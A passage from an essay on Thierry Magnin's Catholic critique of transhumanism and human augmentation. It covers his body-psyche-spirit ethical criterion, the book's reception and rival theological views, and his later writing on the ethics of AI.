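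Epigenetics and brain plasticity are evidence of links between the first two dimensions, but not of a third. According to the sheet, meditation engages the spiritual part of a person and changes the brain, but a psychologist could describe meditation as trained attention without referring to a spirit. Magnin doesn't define "spirit" in either article. In the sheet it is the "fine point of the soul", where the Spirit of God speaks to a person, and no brain scan could confirm or refute that.

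Magnin draws on Maurice Zundel for the idea of growth. Zundel says we arrive in the world with a "prefabricated self" received from the universe, the species and our unconscious. In his view, we become ourselves by discovering an inner life and by giving and receiving, and our roots as persons lie ahead of us. François Cheng, a Chinese-born French writer, says from another tradition that each person's fulfilment lies ahead of them. Magnin ends with Pascal's line that "man infinitely surpasses man", and calls this our true "augmentation".

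A transhumanist could borrow much of this, since Zundel is also dissatisfied with our biological condition and wants people to go beyond it. But for Magnin, people become free *through* their biological limits, which they continue to live with, and in relation to others. A better memory doesn't make anyone more generous, but it doesn't prevent generosity either, and someone who lived two hundred years could follow Zundel's path as well as someone who lived eighty.

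Magnin borrows the phrase "power to be oneself" from Habermas, but it goes back to Kierkegaard. Habermas used it in a 2001 book on genetic engineering, where he worried about parents who design their children. In the dispute with Peter Sloterdijk that Besnier recounts, Habermas similarly asked how clones could become autonomous if someone else had programmed them. That concern is strong for a child whose genome other people have chosen but much weaker for an adult who chooses their own implant, and Magnin doesn't explain how he extends it to the adult.

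Readers without faith can accept some of this alternative. *L'homme du futur* (2019), an essay in the Catholic review *Charitas*, warns that anyone who asks people to receive the human condition as a gift will be told that this falls outside the secular frame. Magnin's best evidence that this frame can be broadened is palliative care, whose staff he praises for treating the whole person. They ask patients, including atheists, about pain, fear and what gives their lives meaning. Almost anyone could accept Magnin's anthropology if "spirit" means roughly what these questions are about, but not if it means the place where God speaks.

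### The exam student and a harder case

Magnin concludes that one of the important ethical criteria is whether a technology respects and promotes the unity and harmony of body, psyche and spirit in their surroundings.

A student who stimulates their brain and memory before an exam raises questions of each kind. For the body, one would ask whether the current is safe for a young brain, whether it disturbs sleep, and whether it improves memory at all. For the psyche, one would ask whether the student feels that the result is their own and would dare to sit the next exam without the device. The spiritual dimension is harder to define, but Magnin's remarks about standing back from what one has memorised suggest asking whether the student still thinks about what the knowledge is for. The student's surroundings also matter, because Habermas's worry applies again if anxious parents bought the device.

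A student who uses stimulation to learn vocabulary faster, and spends the time saved reading novels in the language, would probably pass Magnin's test, while one who uses it to cram for a degree they don't want would fail. These verdicts are sensible, but the second student would also fail if they had used coffee and flash cards instead. The test is about whether someone is studying well, and the technology makes only a modest difference to the result.

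Magnin points out that future astronauts need inner discipline and discernment to cope with stress and the unexpected, and that athletes become champions only if they also have self-mastery. These are odd examples for him to choose, because in both the inner life is valuable for improving performance, which is the standard he criticises transhumanists for using.

The criterion is least helpful when the dimensions conflict. In 2004, Dutch doctors described a man of 62 whose deep brain stimulation controlled his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He could move with the stimulation on but needed to live in a psychiatric hospital, and turning it down cleared his mind but left him bedridden. Neither setting gave him harmony, and Magnin offers no way to weigh a body against a psyche. Magnin would want people to support the man closely, whatever the setting. The "power to be oneself" might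 also be a reason to let the man decide while his mind was clear. His doctors did let him decide, and he chose the stimulation and the hospital.

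## Reception and Magnin's later work

Most of the known responses to Magnin's book come from Catholic institutions, and Magnin himself was the writer or speaker in several cases. The only review found so far is Cassou-Mounat's *Thierry Magnin, Penser l'humain au temps de l'homme augmenté* (2018), which appeared in the February issue (no. 362) of *Projet*, a social-issues journal founded by French Jesuits. The issue's theme, how to measure living well, suits a book that argues against judging people by their performance. The press catalogue of Sciences Po Lyon lists the review without a summary, so it is unclear from the entry whether Cassou-Mounat liked the book. Other papers may well have reviewed it too, since its publisher, Albin Michel, is a large general one.

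### Catholic schools, the bishops and Bourges

By May 2018, the shorter of Magnin's two texts on the book was on the website of France's Catholic schools. Its file name includes "CCIC", which probably stands for the international Catholic centre that works with UNESCO in Paris, so Magnin may not have written it for schools.

Teachers who read only this text would learn more about what Magnin rejects than about what he accepts. He praises medical devices and says that the wish to increase human capacities isn't necessarily bad. But he leaves out the *Plastir* article's list of welcome improvements and its example of a student who stimulates their brain before an exam. A school could have used that example, because pupils are much more likely to meet a classmate with a study drug than someone who hopes to become a cyborg.

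Magnin also complains here that by the time anyone asks the ethical questions, utilitarian aims already dominate, often hidden behind noble therapeutic ones and supported by economic interests. This probably happens, but it is hard to show in a particular case. A company that develops an implant for paralysed patients, and hopes to sell it to healthy people later, may sincerely want to help the patients.

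He ends with disabled people who have overcome the barriers created by society's view of them and their own view of themselves, and offers them as an example to everyone, ill or healthy. He adds that people should work on their weaknesses as a possible place of growth rather than stay with them. Some disabled people would still rather not be held up as an example to others.

In February 2018, the French bishops' conference issued a bioethics sheet that reuses much of Magnin's wording, giving his argument more official standing than any review could. The same conference elected him secretary general that November, so the sheet is better evidence of his influence among the bishops than of how independent readers received the book.

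The association Foi et Culture invited Magnin to lecture in Bourges on 14 December 2021, under a title close to the book's. Its announcement, *Penser l'homme au temps du transhumanisme*, presents him as a physicist and theologian who can bring an inherited humanism into dialogue with contemporary change. It also describes transhumanism as the dream of a new humanity, an "augmented man". This leaves out the most useful distinction in Magnin's argument, since he thinks a person can accept augmentation without being a transhumanist.

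### Other Christian responses

Other Christians also conflated the two. In January 2017, two months before the book came out, the pastor Vincens Hubac (2017) gave a talk on transhumanism for the Protestant parish of Auteuil, in Paris. He said that "transhumanism", "singularity" and "augmented man" all refer to one movement, which is supposed to lead humanity past a point of no return into posthumanism. This usage would make someone who wears a vibrating compass part of the movement. Hubac also cited the Raëlians, a sect that had announced the cloning of a human being, as an example of groups that used the subject for publicity.

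In the foreword to his book on new technologies, published by Éditions des Béatitudes, Tanguy Marie Pouliquen calls for vigilance in a tone he himself describes as declamatory. He asks whether everyone will soon be digitised, augmented and controlled, and whether they will still be human. He worries that technology, once simply a means, is starting to take first place in daily life. He begins with screens, which nearly all his readers use, unlike the brain implants Magnin discusses, which few readers will ever have.

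Rodrigues (2019), in *Anthropologie chrétienne et transhumanisme*, makes a more ambitious theological case. He starts from revelation, whereas Magnin starts from biology. In his view, God made human beings "created creators" who help shape the world and themselves, so he does not object to invention as such. But he thinks that freedom means acting in accordance with an essence that people receive, and that transhumanists want to give themselves their own essence.

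This is a more direct answer to Gilbert Hottois, who holds that our species has no fixed nature, than anything in Magnin's two articles. It is also harder to use outside a religious setting, because someone who doesn't believe in a creator has little reason to think that people have an essence of this kind. A believer would still want to know whether it rules out, say, a stronger immune system. Magnin's test of harmony between body, psyche and spirit is vague, but a doctor could at least begin to apply it to an implant.

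For those who share his faith, Rodrigues's argument about the body is stronger than Magnin's. Christians believe that God took on flesh, and that the body people have now is continuous with the one they will have after the resurrection. On this view, a person who uploaded their mind to be rid of the body would be discarding something God intends to save. Magnin's evidence from brain plasticity can't establish that the body has this significance.

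Rodrigues also notes that Christians have described the human being sometimes as body and soul, and sometimes as body, psyche and spirit. Magnin's three-part view is therefore one Christian account among others, and a Christian who preferred the two-part view could reject transhumanism just as firmly.

Rodrigues is less convincing on ethics. He asks transhumanists the question God asks Cain in Genesis, "Where is your brother?", and says they treat other people as means to their own improvement. He thinks the movement lacks any concern for others. But he has himself warned that transhumanists are too varied to reduce to a single position, and his list of them includes James Hughes, who argues for a democratic version of transhumanism. *The Transhumanist Declaration* also calls for solidarity. The charge would be more convincing if Rodrigues limited it to libertarians such as Max More.

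### Theologians who share the transhumanists' hopes

Some theologians are much friendlier to transhumanism. In a master's thesis at Louvain, *Existe-t-il une version du transhumanisme compatible avec le christianisme*, De Wolf (2023) reports that most theologians find transhumanism incompatible with Christianity, especially with its view of the human being, though this is his impression of the literature and not a count. He adds that several English-speaking theologians, from different churches, see notable similarities between the two. His main example is *Transhumanism and Transcendence* (2011), a collection edited by Ronald Cole-Turner, with contributions from ten theologians and two scientists. According to its back cover, the yearnings of transhumanists, if not their technological methods, have deep affinities with Christian belief.

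That is almost the reverse of Magnin's position, since he accepts many of the methods but objects to the yearning. Yet Christians also hope for a life without death, so a priest can hardly object to the wish itself. Magnin had addressed this in his 2013 book on biotechnologies, where he said that Christians hope to pass through death and learn something from it, whereas transhumanists want to avoid it. His objection would then be to how transhumanists seek a life without death and whose help they rely on. De Wolf makes the same objection when he writes that transhumanists have decided to save themselves from death by their own strength.

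But patients who accept chemotherapy also rely on human strength to put off death, and the Catholic Church does not object. A Christian could want to live to two hundred and still expect to die, and to need God at the end. Max More made a roughly similar appeal in a 2009 article, which De Wolf cites, on why Catholics should support the goal of extending life. Magnin's two articles give such a Christian no clear reason to stop wanting those extra years. His case is much stronger against someone who expects technology to do what Christians think only God can do.

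De Wolf finds the line between repair and augmentation too hard to draw, so he concentrates on death. He draws on the Protestant theologian Eberhard Jüngel, who held that Christ's death gives meaning and hope to our own.

De Wolf also complains that general books on transhumanism tend to avoid the subject. Luc Ferry, he says, gives the moral, metaphysical and religious side of death just two paragraphs in *La révolution transhumaniste* (2016). The complaint also applies to Magnin's text on the schools' website. Magnin says that immortality is the ultimate aim of some transhumanist currents, but he answers them with an argument about vulnerability and never discusses death. He may have wanted an argument that readers without faith could follow. But many of those readers will also want to know what, if anything, is good about dying, and his point about malleable neurons doesn't answer that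 question.

### From implants to artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence was a side issue in the texts of 2017, but it later became one of Magnin's main subjects. *Vers une civilisation de l'algorithme* (Giorgini and Magnin, 2021), subtitled "a Christian look at an ethical challenge", devotes 340 pages to it. Pierre Giorgini is an engineer and a former head of the Catholic University of Lille. Magnin had already referred readers to Giorgini's *La Transition fulgurante* (2014) in 2017. Jérôme Vignon, a former president of the Semaines sociales de France, a yearly Catholic meeting on social questions, wrote the afterword to the 2021 book. The library record lists the book under the ethics of artificial intelligence and big data, and under Christian views of information technology.

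Magnin's 2017 criterion doesn't carry over easily to this subject. One can ask what a brain implant does to the body, psyche and spirit of the person who has it. But an algorithm that sorts job applications may do nothing to the recruiter who uses it and a good deal of harm to applicants who never agreed to it. Judging that harm requires ideas about justice and power as well as an idea of the complete human being.

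This may be why Catholic social teaching is more prominent in his later work. In *Quelques repères de la pensée sociale chrétienne devant la révolution numérique*, Magnin (2024) uses it alongside the body-soul-spirit anthropology to approach the ethical questions that digital technology raises. Much of the argument is familiar, but it now addresses "digitised technosciences", which reduce the human being to a machine, instead of the engineers who simplify living things.

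Magnin now says that scientists have found interactions between biology, psychology and spiritual *practice*, which is an improvement because they can at least study practice. He still says only that these findings "resonate" with the Christian tradition, and adds that the two fields should stay distinct.

Magnin also places digital technology within the theology of continuous creation, which holds that God is still creating and that human beings take part. For Magnin, this includes influencing their own evolution. The idea isn't new for him, since in 2013 he had already described human creativity as a continuation of nature's. But it is missing from the text on the schools' website, where becoming "designers of our evolution" appears only as a transhumanist dream. If people have a God-given share in their own evolution, Magnin can't fault transhumanists merely for wanting to influence it.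 He has to say which influences are good, which brings him close to Rodrigues and his "created creators".

The article ends with points of reference for respecting human dignity, which stress fundamental differences between human and artificial intelligence. People have bodies and childhoods and computers don't, but we can infer little from this about what computers will be able to do, because a program needn't work like a brain to translate a letter or prove a theorem. The differences might help explain why a person who is worse than a program at both tasks still deserves respect. Since the article is about dignity, Magnin probably intends them to support this argument, which no improvement in computers could undermine.

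Magnin continued to write about his older subjects. RelBib lists *L'humain troublé par sa vulnérabilité* ("The human troubled by their vulnerability"), which takes its example from the life sciences and technologies, among his newer titles. In 2022 he published *Foi et neurosciences* ("Faith and neuroscience") with Salvator, the publisher of his 2013 book on biotechnologies. Its subtitle, "a dialogue on the living man", probably echoes Irenaeus, who wrote that the glory of God is a living human being.

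*Compte-rendu de Thierry Magnin, Foi et neurosciences* (Gagnon, 2024) is a three-page review of the book in the journal *Mélanges de science religieuse*. Philippe Gagnon is the principal researcher of a chair on science, technoscience and faith at the Catholic University of Lille, according to *Dr. Philippe Gagnon*, a profile by the International Society for Science and Religion. Magnin worked at the same university at the time, and the journal also comes from there. The review is therefore weak evidence of how neuroscientists or secular philosophers would judge the book, though these ties don't make it unfair.

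Magnin continued teaching after he retired. On 27 January 2026 he gave a training session for the French bishops' conference, "Introduction à l'IA en Église" ("Introduction to AI in the Church"). That summer the diocesan magazine of Vannes, Chrétiens en Morbihan, drew on the session in *Face aux défis posés par l'intelligence artificielle, que répondent les chrétiens* (2026) for its account of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence. In the passage that cites Magnin, the magazine describes the note as combining recent science with older ethical and theological concerns to help readers judge what AI is, what it can do and what responsibilities it creates.

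The Vatican note is close to what Magnin wrote in 2017, though a footnote in a diocesan magazine is weak evidence of what he thinks now. The Vatican wants AI to complement human intelligence, not replace its richness. It also warns that people must go beyond accumulating data and seek wisdom, much as Magnin had asked of the exam student.
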